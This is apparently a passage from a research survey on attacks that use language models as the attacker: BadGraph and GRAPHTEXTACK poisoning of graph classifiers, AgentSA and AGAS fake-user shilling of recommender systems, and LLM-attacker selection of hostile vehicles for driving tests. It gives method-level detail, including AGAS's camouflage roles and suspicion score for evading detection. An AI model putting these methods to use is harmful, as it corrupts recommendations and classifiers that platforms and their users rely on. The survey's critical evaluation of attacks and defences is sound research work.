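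Ordinary code begins by shortening the list of possible links. The attacker trains a graph network of its own, which represents every node as a vector, and retrieves the five nodes whose vectors are least similar to the target node's. The language model, DeepSeek-V3, then works through two prompts. The first covers the links:

1. It summarises why the target node's neighbours are linked to it.
2. It picks the most relevant neighbour, and the attack deletes that link.
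3. It picks the least related of the five retrieved nodes, and the attack adds a link to it.

In response to the second prompt, the language model names a keyword that reflects the new neighbour's category, then writes a new title that includes the keyword and keeps some of the original words. The link and the title therefore suggest the same wrong class. None of the printed instructions mentions an attack, and each would pass as an ordinary question about related papers.

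In a printed example, the target node is "A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation". The language model cut its link to another paper on information maximisation and blind separation. It chose "Type Inheritance in Strongly Typed Genetic Programming" from the five distant candidates, on the grounds that the other four had some connection with optimisation.

The text edit may change what a title means, because the prompt requires only that the new title keep some of the original words. If a paper's only text now names genetic programming, a classifier that assigns the paper to that field may be classifying the new title correctly. Chen and colleagues score every answer against the original label, so some of the accuracy loss may reflect changes in meaning rather than classifier errors. Asking human readers to classify the rewritten titles would have shown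 how much.

### Results by network and encoder

Chen and colleagues tested three encoders. TF-IDF counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones. SBERT is a pretrained language model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. In TAPE, a large language model writes an explanation of each text and predicts its class, and a smaller language model learns from the explanation and the original text.

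The five target networks differ in how they combine neighbours. GraphSAGE samples a fixed number of them and learns how to merge their features, while GIN sums their features in a way designed to distinguish different neighbourhoods. TAGCN draws on nodes several links away in a single layer. R-GCN, a version of GCN built to resist attacks, represents each node as a probability distribution and gives less weight to uncertain nodes. The table shows accuracy on Cora, which has 2,708 papers in seven classes, before and after the full attack.

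| Target | TF-IDF | SBERT | TAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.48 → 71.33 | 87.11 → 56.00 | 89.70 → 69.93 |
| R-GCN | 86.67 → 70.89 | 87.33 → 56.67 | 89.63 → 72.89 |
| GIN | 85.93 → 63.04 | 85.70 → 47.04 | 88.52 → 65.56 |
| GraphSAGE | 84.96 → 54.67 | 86.00 → 39.93 | 87.85 → 48.89 |
| TAGCN | 87.33 → 73.93 | 88.22 → 51.19 | 88.07 → 69.56 |

GraphSAGE lost the most with every encoder: 30 percentage points with TF-IDF, 46 with SBERT and 39 with TAPE. Its original design keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours' features, so the neighbours probably dilute a misleading title less than in a GCN.

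All five networks lost 15 to 24 points more accuracy with SBERT than with TF-IDF. Results on the other two graphs do not support the general conclusion that an attacker model does more harm when the target's encoder has learned similar meanings. The next table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points on OGBN-Arxiv, a graph of 169,343 papers in 40 classes, and on part of OGBN-Products, with 54,025 products in 47 classes.

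| Target | Arxiv: TF-IDF | SBERT | TAPE | Products: TF-IDF | SBERT | TAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 6.8 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 17.4 | 9.7 | 13.7 |
| R-GCN | 11.4 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 15.2 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| GIN | 22.0 | 24.8 | 52.5 | 32.0 | 14.9 | 19.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 26.4 | 22.4 | 49.4 | 33.9 | 28.5 | 23.9 |
| TAGCN | 9.5 | 10.0 | 21.9 | 11.8 | 7.8 | 9.1 |

On Products, every network lost less with SBERT than with TF-IDF, the reverse of the result on Cora. On Arxiv, the losses with these two encoders were similar. With TAPE, three networks lost more than twice as much as with SBERT, and the other two lost less. So a richer encoder is not consistently more vulnerable, and the SBERT result on Cora does not represent the attack as a whole.

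Richer encoders usually made the target more robust to attacks that change only links. On Cora, for example, the GCN lost the most to random link edits with TF-IDF and the least, 6.5 points, with TAPE. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026), a larger study with similar results, combined eight language-model encoders with three graph networks and found the combinations much more robust than a baseline with simple word features. The attacks were established methods for altering links or texts. To check whether the encoders had memorised the answers, the study included a graph released after many of the language models, and it found no systematic link between such leakage and robustness.

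### Text alone, links alone and both

Chen and colleagues also ran BadGraph with only its text edits and with only its link edits. These are the accuracies on Cora with SBERT, alongside the accuracy with the random link edits.

| Target | No attack | Random links | Text only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.11 | 79.04 | 80.15 | 78.07 | 56.00 |
| R-GCN | 87.33 | 76.00 | 80.30 | 79.11 | 56.67 |
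| GIN | 85.70 | 75.33 | 77.70 | 76.00 | 47.04 |
| GraphSAGE | 86.00 | 76.00 | 64.30 | 70.15 | 39.93 |
| TAGCN | 88.22 | 76.74 | 79.04 | 83.26 | 51.19 |

For every network, the combined attack caused a larger loss than the text and link attacks' separate losses added together. The GCN lost 7 points from text edits alone, 9 from link edits alone, and 31 from both together. The example with papers A, B and C shows how this can happen. Each change reduces the right class's lead, and the answer flips only when that lead is gone.

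The attack also works better when the link and the title are based on the same distant node. When Chen and colleagues based them on different distant nodes, accuracy was 8 to 26 points higher than under the normal attack, depending on the network. Rewording the prompts changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

The language model's choice of links is less impressive on its own. Random edits did more damage to all five networks with TF-IDF, including the GCN, and to three of the five with SBERT. This may be partly because BadGraph always uses one of its two edits for a deletion, while the other attacks could make any two changes.

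It is also unclear how much the language model contributes to the full attack. Most of the rival attacks could change only links, whereas BadGraph could also rewrite titles. WTGIA did use text, but it injected 20 nodes into Cora and left the attacked nodes' titles unchanged. A fairer control would link each node to a random one of its five distant candidates and insert a word typical of that candidate's class into the node's title.

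Two other tests suggest that such a control might do well, because the quality of the shortlist mattered more than which of three language models chose from it. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 4 or Qwen-Plus as the attacker model changed the accuracy of four graph networks by at most 4 points. Using a GCN instead of a graph attention network to retrieve the distant nodes had a larger effect, raising GraphSAGE's accuracy after the attack from 39.93 to 54.07.

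### GraphTextack: searching by query

BadGraph finalizes its edits without seeing any response from the target, whereas *GRAPHTEXTACK*, from November 2025, tests its candidates on the target. GRAPHTEXTACK is a poisoning attack that adds nodes to the training graph to lower accuracy across the whole graph. It targets graph networks whose features come from a language model, but it uses an evolutionary search rather than a language model to make the attacker's decisions.

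Each candidate in the search describes a new node, its links and a way of generating its text features. The number of links follows the pattern of the existing graph, so that the node does not stand out. The search scores a candidate s by

fitness(s) = α · Δconf(s) + β · PR(s)

where Δconf measures the disturbance to the target's predictions, PR measures the candidate's influence in the wider graph, and α and β set the balance. The program keeps the best candidates, combines their links and text strategies in pairs, changes some at random, and scores the new generation. After a fixed number of generations it injects the winner and starts again for the next node.

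This attack queries the target many times, while BadGraph never does. With 50 candidates, 20 generations and 10 new nodes, for example, the program would score candidates 10,000 times, although it can reuse stored answers. The attack also needs a model that already answers queries and an owner who later retrains it on the altered graph. However, the attacker can discover weaknesses unrelated to the meaning of the texts.

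The *GRAPHTEXTACK* experiments covered five graphs and two target models, and the attack outperformed 12 others. Preliminary tests supported attacking text and links together. Attacks on text alone typically lowered accuracy by less than 5 per cent, and attacks on links needed either white-box access or random changes to more than 10 per cent of all links to do similar damage.

### Carrying over to other models

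An attacker who does not know the target's encoder needs edits that work on several encoders. Experiments with WTGIA partly test whether edits transfer this way, because WTGIA chooses its words for a target that represents text by word counts. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Products, it lowered GIN's accuracy by 17 points when the encoder was TF-IDF, but by only 2.5 points when it was SBERT. The difference was smaller for other networks, and R-GCN lost more accuracy with SBERT than with TF-IDF. *Intruding with Words* had already reported that defenders could easily strengthen their models by changing the encoder.

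An attack on a node's text may transfer better to other models when a language model rewrites the text for its meaning. *ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested 13 models that classify nodes in graphs they have never trained on. Four are built on graph networks, and the other nine pass the graph to a language model. The attacker prepared every edit using one surrogate, a GCN with SBERT features. For the text attack, the attacker gave a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, the context of a node's neighbourhood and asked for a new text of similar length that would move the node away from its predicted class and from the most common class among its neighbours. All 13 models then received the same rewritten texts.

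Accuracy fell by an average of 8.3 per cent of its starting value for the four graph-network models, and by 20 to 21 per cent for the two groups of language-model classifiers. The attack rewrote only 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the test nodes, an average of 23 per cent. If those nodes were a fair sample, errors on them alone could have lowered accuracy by at most about 23 per cent of its starting value. The language-model classifiers lost nearly that much, and the graph networks lost a little over a third of it. Among the graph networks, the average loss ranged from 4.4 per cent for G2P2 to 12.4 per cent for GraphCLIP, which was the most accurate of the four without an attack.

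The rewritten texts transferred to every model to some degree, whereas TextFooler, an older attack that swaps individual words, transferred poorly. But the 13 models differ in training and design as well as in their encoders. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the encoder alone, so their results cannot show how much of the difference in transfer is due to the encoder.

The pattern reversed for link edits and injected nodes. Link edits lowered the graph networks' accuracy by 18.4 per cent on average, and injection with WTGIA lowered it by 19.2 per cent. The language-model classifiers lost about 3 per cent or less to link edits and between 0.7 and 7 per cent to injection. These classifiers can still use the target node's own text, which the attacks leave unchanged. The figures cannot be used to rank the attacks, because a budget in links or nodes is not comparable with a budget in rewritten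 texts.

This difference matters for the harshest later assessment of ATAG-LLM, in *S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). That paper used ATAG-LLM, WTGIA and BadGraph as baselines for a new attack in which several language-model agents plan an edit, test it on a surrogate graph network and revise it. The targets were three models that feed graph information into a language model. With one injected node and at most two links for each target node, ATAG-LLM succeeded on between 0.4 and 11 per cent of the nodes that the target model had first classified correctly. It was the best of the older attacks in 4 of 12 combinations of graph and target model. Every injection attack did poorly, including the new one, whose highest rate was 12.7 per cent. Since language-model classifiers resist injection, these rates may understate how well ATAG-LLM would work against an ordinary graph network.

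BadGraph did better in the same study. When attackers could edit existing nodes, its success rate ranged from 15.6 to 42.5 per cent, and it was the best of the older attacks in 9 of 12 combinations. In the other three it lost to Nettack, a 2018 method that uses no language model. Against one target on Cora, Nettack succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts and BadGraph in 19 per cent. Li, Zheng and colleagues required the revised text to stay similar to the original, which probably made BadGraph less effective than in its own paper. Their own attack beat all the others in every combination, but they also designed the test.

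### Detection and defence

Chen and colleagues used BadGraph to attack 1,000 nodes in Arxiv, and the graph's homophily (the average similarity between linked nodes) fell only from 0.8184 to 0.8182. They argue that the attack is hard to notice because this change is so small. But the attack altered only 0.17 per cent of the links, and no attack of that size could have moved the average by more than about 0.002, even if it added absurd links.

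Li, Zheng and colleagues had a language model read the two texts connected by each new link and rate the link's plausibility from 1 to 6. The table shows the share of links that scored 5 or 6. ATAG-LLM's figures are for injected nodes, and BadGraph's are for edits to existing nodes.

| Graph | Original links | ATAG-LLM | BadGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 66.9% | 2.9% | 41.6% |
| PubMed | 87.1% | 2.4% | 46.5% |
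| Arxiv | 63.9% | 1.3% | 24.5% |
| Products | 52.4% | 0.3% | 22.6% |

BadGraph's links look more natural, probably because the rewritten title contains a word from the new neighbour's field. ATAG-LLM's prompts keep the new text on topic, but few of its links were judged plausible. Removing the links that scored 1 or 2 made several of the older attacks much less successful on Cora. The same filter might work as a defence, but a strict threshold would discard real citations, because a third of Cora's genuine links also score below the top two ratings.

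Defences that rely only on similarity can leave a network less accurate under attack than it would be with no defence. RUNG, for example, gives less weight to links that look suspicious. On Cora with SBERT, BadGraph lowered RUNG's accuracy from 85.45% to 35.11%, below all five of the networks without this defence, while no other attack brought it under 78%. Chen and colleagues explain that the edits lead RUNG to give the false link too much weight, because the changed title makes the node more similar to the false neighbour and less similar to its genuine ones.

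Adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked examples, raised accuracy under BadGraph by only 1.6 to 3.9 points. The figures match the TF-IDF results, so this test seems to have left out SBERT, even though the attack was much stronger on Cora with SBERT. In *ZeroGAR*, two defences that assess links by how similar the connected nodes are gave no consistent protection against link edits, and one of them, GNNGuard, substantially lowered accuracy on unattacked graphs.

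Ma and colleagues had more success with a defence that uses embeddings from language models to clean the graph. It substantially improved robustness to poisoning and sometimes raised accuracy above what it was on the unattacked graph. They did not test it against BadGraph, which rewrites titles and so would also change the embeddings that the cleaning depends on.

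## Recommender systems: inventing users and reviews

An attacker can open new accounts on a shopping site but usually cannot change what other people have bought or reviewed. The site's recommender system learns from every account's ratings, so fake ratings from the new accounts can alter the recommendations genuine users receive. Researchers call this form of poisoning a shilling attack. It can promote or demote an item, and all the experiments below promote items.

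### How fake ratings move an item

Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating of an item from the ratings of people with similar taste. In this invented example, four readers have rated novels from 1 to 5, and Ana has not read *Comet* or *Lantern*.

| Reader | Harbour | Orchard | Comet | Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
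| Cleo | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Dev | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

A simple method compares Ana with each of the others on the two novels she has rated. If their ratings differ by d on average, the other reader gets a weight of 1/(1 + d). Ben agrees with Ana exactly and has a weight of 1. Cleo differs by 1 and has a weight of 0.5, while Dev differs by 3 and has a weight of 0.25. The predicted rating is the weighted average:

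Comet: (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 2) / 1.75 = 3.71

Lantern: (1 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 4) / 1.75 = 2.57

The site therefore recommends *Comet* first. Suppose the publisher of *Lantern* opens two accounts that copy Ana's ratings of *Harbour* and *Orchard* and give *Lantern* a 5. Each account has a weight of 1, so the prediction for *Lantern* becomes (4.5 + 5 + 5) / 3.75 = 3.87, and *Lantern* moves to the top of Ana's list. If the accounts had copied Dev's ratings instead, the publisher would have needed seven accounts. A fake user's ratings of other items, known as filler ratings, make the account look ordinary and also determine which genuine users it influences.

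Larger systems often use matrix factorisation, which gives every user and item a vector and predicts a rating from the dot product of the two. Filler ratings matter here too, because they help determine the fake user's vector, and the promoted item's vector shifts to fit the users who rate it highly.

### Building a fake user

In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to simulate the fake users. They called the attack Agent4SR, then renamed it AgentSA for the conference version, *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), which reports the same main results.

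The attacker knows the promoted item's title and category, and sees whatever items the site displays to a new account. It has no access to other users' ratings and gets no feedback on whether the attack is working. Most older attacks need more than this, such as the average rating of each item or a list of the most popular ones. The attacker model, GPT-4o-mini, works in five steps:

1. It describes the promoted item's features and invents a person who would like it, with an age, gender, occupation, interests and reviewing habits. For a large display screen, the examples include a software engineer of 28 and a retired woman of 70 who watches television.
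2. A second prompt asks whether this person would really prefer the item. If the answer is no, the model invents another person. It then selects a varied set from all the candidates.
3. Each fake user gives the promoted item the highest rating and a favourable review.
4. The site shows the fake user a batch of other items. The model picks those that suit the persona and rates them, after looking up the persona's three most recent ratings or reviews and the three about the most similar items.
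5. It drafts a review of each chosen item, then rewrites the draft to mention features that the item shares with the promoted one. A review of a game controller, for example, gained the phrase "peripheral devices", which also describes the screen.

The experimenters added the fake ratings and reviews to the genuine data and trained the target on both. They had no live site, so they drew each batch of items at random, favoring popular ones. The batches therefore gave the fake users some indirect information about popularity, although the attacker never received a popularity list.

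The data came from three Amazon categories: books (3,441 users and 3,569 items), car products (2,700 and 3,090) and pet supplies (880 and 522). The attacks added 5 per cent as many fake users as there were genuine ones, or about 172, 135 and 44. That is a lot for such sparse data. The average book had about 12 ratings, so a promoted book would receive roughly 14 fake top ratings for every genuine rating. Even crude fake users should therefore have a considerable effect.

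### Targets that use only ratings

Two of the four targets, NMF and NeuNMF, used ratings alone. NMF is matrix factorisation with no negative numbers in its vectors, and NeuNMF uses a neural network to combine the vectors. Gu and colleagues compared AgentSA with six older attacks that follow fixed rules. The random attack rates random filler items around the site's overall average. The "average over popular" attack rates only popular items, each around its own average. The segmented attack is meant to give top ratings to items that likely buyers of the promoted item enjoy, but they lacked the data for this and used the most popular items instead. The mixed attack combines several of these rules.

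The table shows the percentage of users who had the promoted item in their top ten after the attack, averaged over ten randomly chosen items. The papers do not report this percentage before the attack, but it can be estimated. If every user is recommended ten of 3,569 books, the average book appears in 10/3,569, or 0.28 per cent, of the lists.

| Target | Data | Average item | Random attack | Best older attack | AgentSA |
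|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | Books | 0.28 | 9.97 | 18.86 (segmented) | 18.91 |
| NMF | Car products | 0.32 | 1.21 | 3.20 (segmented) | 6.18 |
| NMF | Pet supplies | 1.92 | 6.96 | 11.60 (segmented) | 9.34 |
| NeuNMF | Books | 0.28 | 4.14 | 4.38 (popular) | 5.48 |
| NeuNMF | Car products | 0.32 | 1.28 | 1.42 (mixed) | 2.25 |
| NeuNMF | Pet supplies | 1.92 | 14.96 | 15.75 (mixed) | 18.85 |

AgentSA beat the random attack in all six cases and the best rule in five, although its lead on books with NMF was only 0.05 points. The attacks differed less in their effect on predicted ratings. On books, AgentSA raised NMF's prediction for the promoted item by 0.74 and the random attack raised it by 0.65, so most of that rise did not need a language model.

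A higher predicted rating did not always bring more exposure. For books, AgentSA raised NeuNMF's predicted rating by 0.91, more than it raised NMF's, but the promoted book appeared in far fewer recommendation lists under NeuNMF.

### Targets that also read reviews

The other two targets each use one neural network to represent the user and another for the item. Both draw on ratings and review text, which one target merges early in the calculation and the other merges late. The older attacks produce no text, so Gu and colleagues tested each one first with random numbers in place of the review's vector, and then with reviews written by a fine-tuned language model from an earlier attack, R-Trojan. The version with written reviews is a useful control because the reviews are fluent but contain nothing designed to help the promoted item.

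| Target | Data | Average item | Random attack, no text | Best older attack | AgentSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Books | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 1.12 |
| Early | Car products | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Early | Pet supplies | 1.92 | 2.12 | 2.32 | 2.69 |
| Late | Books | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Late | Car products | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Late | Pet supplies | 1.92 | 1.92 | 2.05 | 2.10 |

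In every row, the best older attack was one that used the fluent reviews. AgentSA outperformed it in five of the six cases, but the promoted items gained little exposure. On car products, they appeared about as often as an average item would with no attack. AgentSA had a clearer effect on books with the early-merging target, where 1.12 per cent corresponds to about 39 of the 3,441 users. The targets that use reviews were much harder to manipulate than the ratings-only ones, but they also differ in design, so the experiment does not show whether using reviews made them harder to manipulate.

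AgentSA was more effective when the promoted item was among the least popular fifth of items, and it had more influence on the least active users. An unpopular item has fewer real ratings to outweigh the fake ones, and a recommender has less information about the tastes of someone who rarely uses the site.

### Product knowledge, taste and text

Gu and colleagues removed parts of AgentSA one at a time, but only on books and only for the two target systems that use reviews. The table shows the percentage of recommendation lists that contained the promoted book.

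| Version | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Random personas | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| No step to vary the personas | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| No recall of similar items | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| No recall of recent items | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| No written reviews | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Reviews without the added features | 0.78 | 0.56 |

Replacing the tailored personas with random ones reduced exposure by about 30 per cent for both targets. This fits the example of Ana, where fake users with the right tastes had much more influence. But the persona affects the choice of items, the ratings and the reviews, so the test does not show which of these mattered. The comparison also lacks a simple program that rates items in the promoted item's category highly, which would be close to a proper segmented attack.

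Fluent text alone did very little to raise exposure. With the early-merging target, ordinary reviews raised it from 0.72 to 0.78 per cent, and adding the promoted item's features raised it to 1.12 per cent. With the late-merging target, ordinary reviews did slightly worse than random numbers, but the gap of 0.02 percentage points amounts to less than one reader, and the table does not include the range over repeated runs.

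Gu and colleagues suggest that AgentSA did best on books because the language model knows more about them, but they did not test the effect of product knowledge separately. Books were the only category where AgentSA beat every older attack on every measure. But its lead in exposure with NMF was tiny on books, while on car products it nearly doubled the best rival's result. Replacing the titles with codes, or using products released after the model's training, would test the explanation directly.

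### What coordination adds

AgentSA's fake users act separately, and none adapts if the attack is failing. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, September 2026) introduced AGAS, in which a coordinating language model directs a group of fake users over up to 18 rounds. These users supply ratings and other interactions but no reviews.

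In each round, the coordinator assigns every account a role. "Profilers" rate popular or related items to test how the site responds, "snipers" promote the item, and "camouflageurs" rate ordinary items to build up a normal history. The rest stay inactive. The coordinator first has some accounts rate the promoted item directly. If the item's rank improves, the coordinator assumes the target uses something like matrix factorisation. If not, it assumes a graph network, which spreads information along the links between users and items. It then looks for "bridge" items that the promoted item's genuine raters have also rated. When a fake user rates both a bridge item and the promoted item, the graph gains a short path from the promoted item to the bridge item's other raters.

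The coordinator slows the attack down when it suspects that the site is resisting. Its suspicion score for a round is

q = min(1, 0.2(d + δ + m + s + g))

where each part runs from 0 to 1. The share of actions the site rejected is d, and δ estimates how far the site discounted the rest. The share of promotional actions that hardly moved the item's rank is m, and s reflects how many recent rounds showed signs of resistance. The largest overlap between two fake users' choices is g: if two accounts each rate four items and have two in common, their overlap is 2/6. When q is high, the coordinator rests suspicious accounts and brings in cleaner ones.

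AGAS tracks the item's rank by reading the recommendations that the site gives to the attacker's fake accounts. It also needs data on which genuine users rated which items to find bridges, and the published algorithm takes the full table of genuine ratings as input. AgentSA has access to neither the recommendations nor the genuine users' ratings.

The table shows the percentage of test users with the promoted item in their top ten. It covers unpopular items and four of the ten combinations of data and target in which the target was a form of matrix factorisation or a neural variant of it. Nguyen and colleagues gave every attack the same number of fake users in each comparison. Exposure rose steadily as they increased that number from 0.5 to 3 per cent of all users. AUSH trains a neural network to imitate genuine rating profiles, PoisonRec uses reinforcement learning, and AgentAttack has a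 language model choose among fake profiles made by older attacks.

| Data and target | No attack | Random | AUSH | PoisonRec | AgentSA | AgentAttack | AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, MF | 0.18 | 0.41 | 1.06 | 1.34 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 4.00 |
| MovieLens-1M, NCF | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 1.76 |
| Amazon, MF | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 1.61 |
| Netflix, NeuMF | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.96 |

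In all ten combinations, AGAS reached 2.4 to 2.9 times as many users as the best competing attack. AgentSA beat AUSH in all ten and PoisonRec in eight, although AUSH and PoisonRec both train a model before attacking. AgentAttack beat AgentSA in six of the ten without simulating anyone's taste, though it first tests its choices on a surrogate.

A second experiment suggests a much smaller benefit from coordination. Nguyen and colleagues ran both AgentSA and AGAS with each of six language models. With GPT-5.1, AgentSA reached 3.45 per cent of users and AGAS 4.06. With Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, they reached 1.78 and 2.24 per cent. Across the six models, AGAS's lead was between 18 and 26 per cent, compared with its threefold lead on MovieLens-100K. The paper does not identify the data or target for this experiment, or the language model behind each attack in the main comparison, so it is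 unclear why the two results differ so much.

The experiment shows that a more capable language model makes both attacks stronger. Removing the coordinator, the memory or the feedback signals weakened AGAS most when it ran on Gemma 2 2B. Removing the search for bridge items weakened the attack more against graph networks than against NeuMF, as expected from the method's design. Nguyen and colleagues did not replace the coordinator with an ordinary program, which could calculate the same scores and follow fixed rules for changing roles. They also did not test whether the attack depends on recognising the items.

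### Detecting the fake users

The studies' results differ on how easy AgentSA's users are to detect. Gu and colleagues tried two detectors that examine ratings, and both did worse against AgentSA than against any of the six rule-based attacks. They present these results only as a chart and did not test any detector that reads reviews. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, five other detectors caught between 74 and 91 per cent of AgentSA's users. Two of the five look for groups of similar accounts. Nguyen and colleagues attribute these two detectors' success to the shared prompts, which give the fake users overlapping histories.

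The same five detectors caught only 26 to 35 per cent of AGAS's users, but these figures are hard to accept. On MovieLens-100K, one detector had 0.385 accuracy, 0.360 precision and 0.345 recall against AGAS. These numbers are consistent only if about half the tested accounts were fake and the detector wrongly flagged about 58 per cent of the genuine ones. The same calculation for AgentSA gives a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent. Detectors should catch fewer fake users when those users blend in, but that does not explain why a detector would flag most genuine users.

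Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026, *TH-GNN*) built a detector that combines review text, the graph of users and items, and the timing of each account's reviews. They tested it on fake users made with Agent4SR, the earlier name for AgentSA, numbering 0.5, 1 and 5 per cent as many as the genuine users. The table gives the range over four datasets.

| Detector | Fake users caught | Genuine users flagged |
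|---|---|---|
| Rating statistics | 72–74% | 12.5% |
| Review text only | 74–76% | 9.6% |
| Graph only | 74–76% | 11.0% |
| Combined (TH-GNN) | 83–84% | 4.4% |

TH-GNN caught 93 to 95 per cent of the fake users in a random attack, so the language model's fake users were harder to detect. Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when fake users are rare. Among 1,000 genuine users and five fake ones, TH-GNN would catch about four of the fakes and wrongly flag 44 genuine users.

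This also conflicts with the F1 scores in the paper. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged accounts that are fake. The table's figures imply an F1 of about 0.61 at the highest injection rate, and it would be lower at lower rates, yet Swarup and colleagues report an average of 0.825. The text-only result raises another doubt, because one of the four datasets, MovieLens-1M, contains no reviews, yet the text-only detector reportedly caught 75 per cent of the fake users there, about as many as on the datasets with reviews.

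Timing may help detect an attacker who posts many reviews in a short burst. AgentSA does not require a burst, and an attacker could spread the reviews over several weeks. AGAS already keeps some accounts inactive in each round. *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have not yet systematically matched defences to the characteristics of attacks. For simulated users, that would mean testing detectors based on ratings, text and timing on the same fake accounts, mixed with a realistic share of genuine users.

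## Driving and reinforcement-learning policies: choosing the adversary and its goal

Fake users harm a recommender because the recommender learns from them. A self-driving car has usually finished learning by the time an attacker meets it, but it still has to respond to other road users, and the attacker may control one of them. The car steers and brakes according to a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The attacker makes another vehicle behave in a way that causes the policy to fail, without changing the policy's code or sensors. This is a form of evasion, and the edit budget is the number of vehicles the attacker controls. The experiments below all ran in simulators, and most aimed to find faults in driving policies before they are used on roads.

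### Winning without standing up

Robot games made the idea of attacking a policy through another player well known. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained adversaries against a fixed target policy by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The adversary could observe the target's actions without limit but had no access to the target's parameters. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative otherwise.

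In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games, while an adversarial one won 86 per cent, although it never stood up and lay on the ground in contorted positions. It had trained for less than 3 per cent as long as the runner.

Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's view of the adversary with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner now won 99 per cent of games, so the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner saw, not by blocking it. Strange behaviour alone was not enough, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games. Further training against the adversary protected the runner from that adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new one.

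In this attack, a person chose which agent would be hostile and what reward it would pursue, and no language model was involved. In later studies, a language model makes one of these two choices.

### LLM-attacker: choosing the hostile vehicle

A recorded traffic scene may contain dozens of vehicles, few of which could plausibly hit the target. In *LLM-attacker*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025) used a language model to choose among the vehicles. In a driving simulator, they rebuilt 485 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real traffic recordings.

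The attacker model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, does not read the scenes one by one. It writes a function in code that takes the states of all the vehicles in a scene and picks out the best attackers. It develops this function in a loop:

1. The first prompt asks for a function and tells the model to consider which factors matter, how they change over time and how to weight them.
2. An ordinary program applies the function to the scenes, runs the attacks in the simulator and records the success rate.
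3. The second prompt shows the model its code, the success rate and the previous version, and asks for suggestions.
4. The third prompt asks for new code based on these suggestions. The model writes up to 11 candidates per round, and the first one to beat the current version in a small test replaces it.

Once the success rate is high, the model may at first change only details such as weights, because large revisions could ruin a good function. Mei and colleagues ran the whole loop three times, averaging 4.4 hours per run, and kept the best function.

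A different program then decides where the chosen vehicle drives. The method comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, who used no language model and attacked with whichever vehicle the Waymo data labelled as an "object of interest". A traffic-forecasting model, DenseTNT, proposes several paths that the vehicle might take and gives a probability for each. The program compares these with recent drives by the target and gives path i the score

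score(i) = pᵢ Σⱼ qⱼ cᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the probability of the path and qⱼ is the weight of the target's drive j. If the two vehicles would first touch at time step k, then cᵢⱼ is αᵏ, with α at or slightly below 1, and if they would never touch it is 0.

For example, let α be 0.99 and suppose the target has two recorded drives, each weighted 0.5. An oncoming car will probably stay in its lane (p = 0.8), where it hits nothing and scores 0. A drift across the centre line (p = 0.15) would hit the target in one of the two drives at step 30 and score 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.056. A violent swerve (p = 0.05) would hit the target in both drives at step 10 and score 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The program chooses the drift because the swerve is too unlikely.

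Mei and colleagues compared the language model's function with three other ways of choosing vehicles: at random, by how soon they would reach the target, and by a "kinetic field", a formula for the danger that a moving vehicle creates around it. The table shows the percentage of scenes that ended in a collision. In the "replay" columns, the target repeats its recorded drive and cannot react. In the "policy" columns, the target is a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning.

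| Choice of vehicle | One vehicle: replay | policy | Two vehicles: replay | policy | Five vehicles: replay | policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.1 | 22.1 | 39.0 | 26.9 | 63.8 | 36.9 |
| Soonest to collide | 54.2 | 37.9 | 76.3 | 45.4 | 87.5 | 54.0 |
| Kinetic field | 57.7 | 37.5 | 83.1 | 44.6 | 91.9 | 54.8 |
| LLM-attacker | 63.5 | 45.0 | 90.4 | 50.8 | 93.5 | 54.8 |

Every row uses the same path-planning method, so the differences come from the choice of vehicle. This makes the language model's contribution easier to measure than in most attacks with several components. When the attacker controlled one vehicle against the policy, choosing the vehicle that would collide soonest raised the collision rate by 16 points over random choice, and the language model's function added another 7 points. The function's advantage shrank as the attacker controlled more vehicles, and with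 five, the kinetic field did as well as the function.

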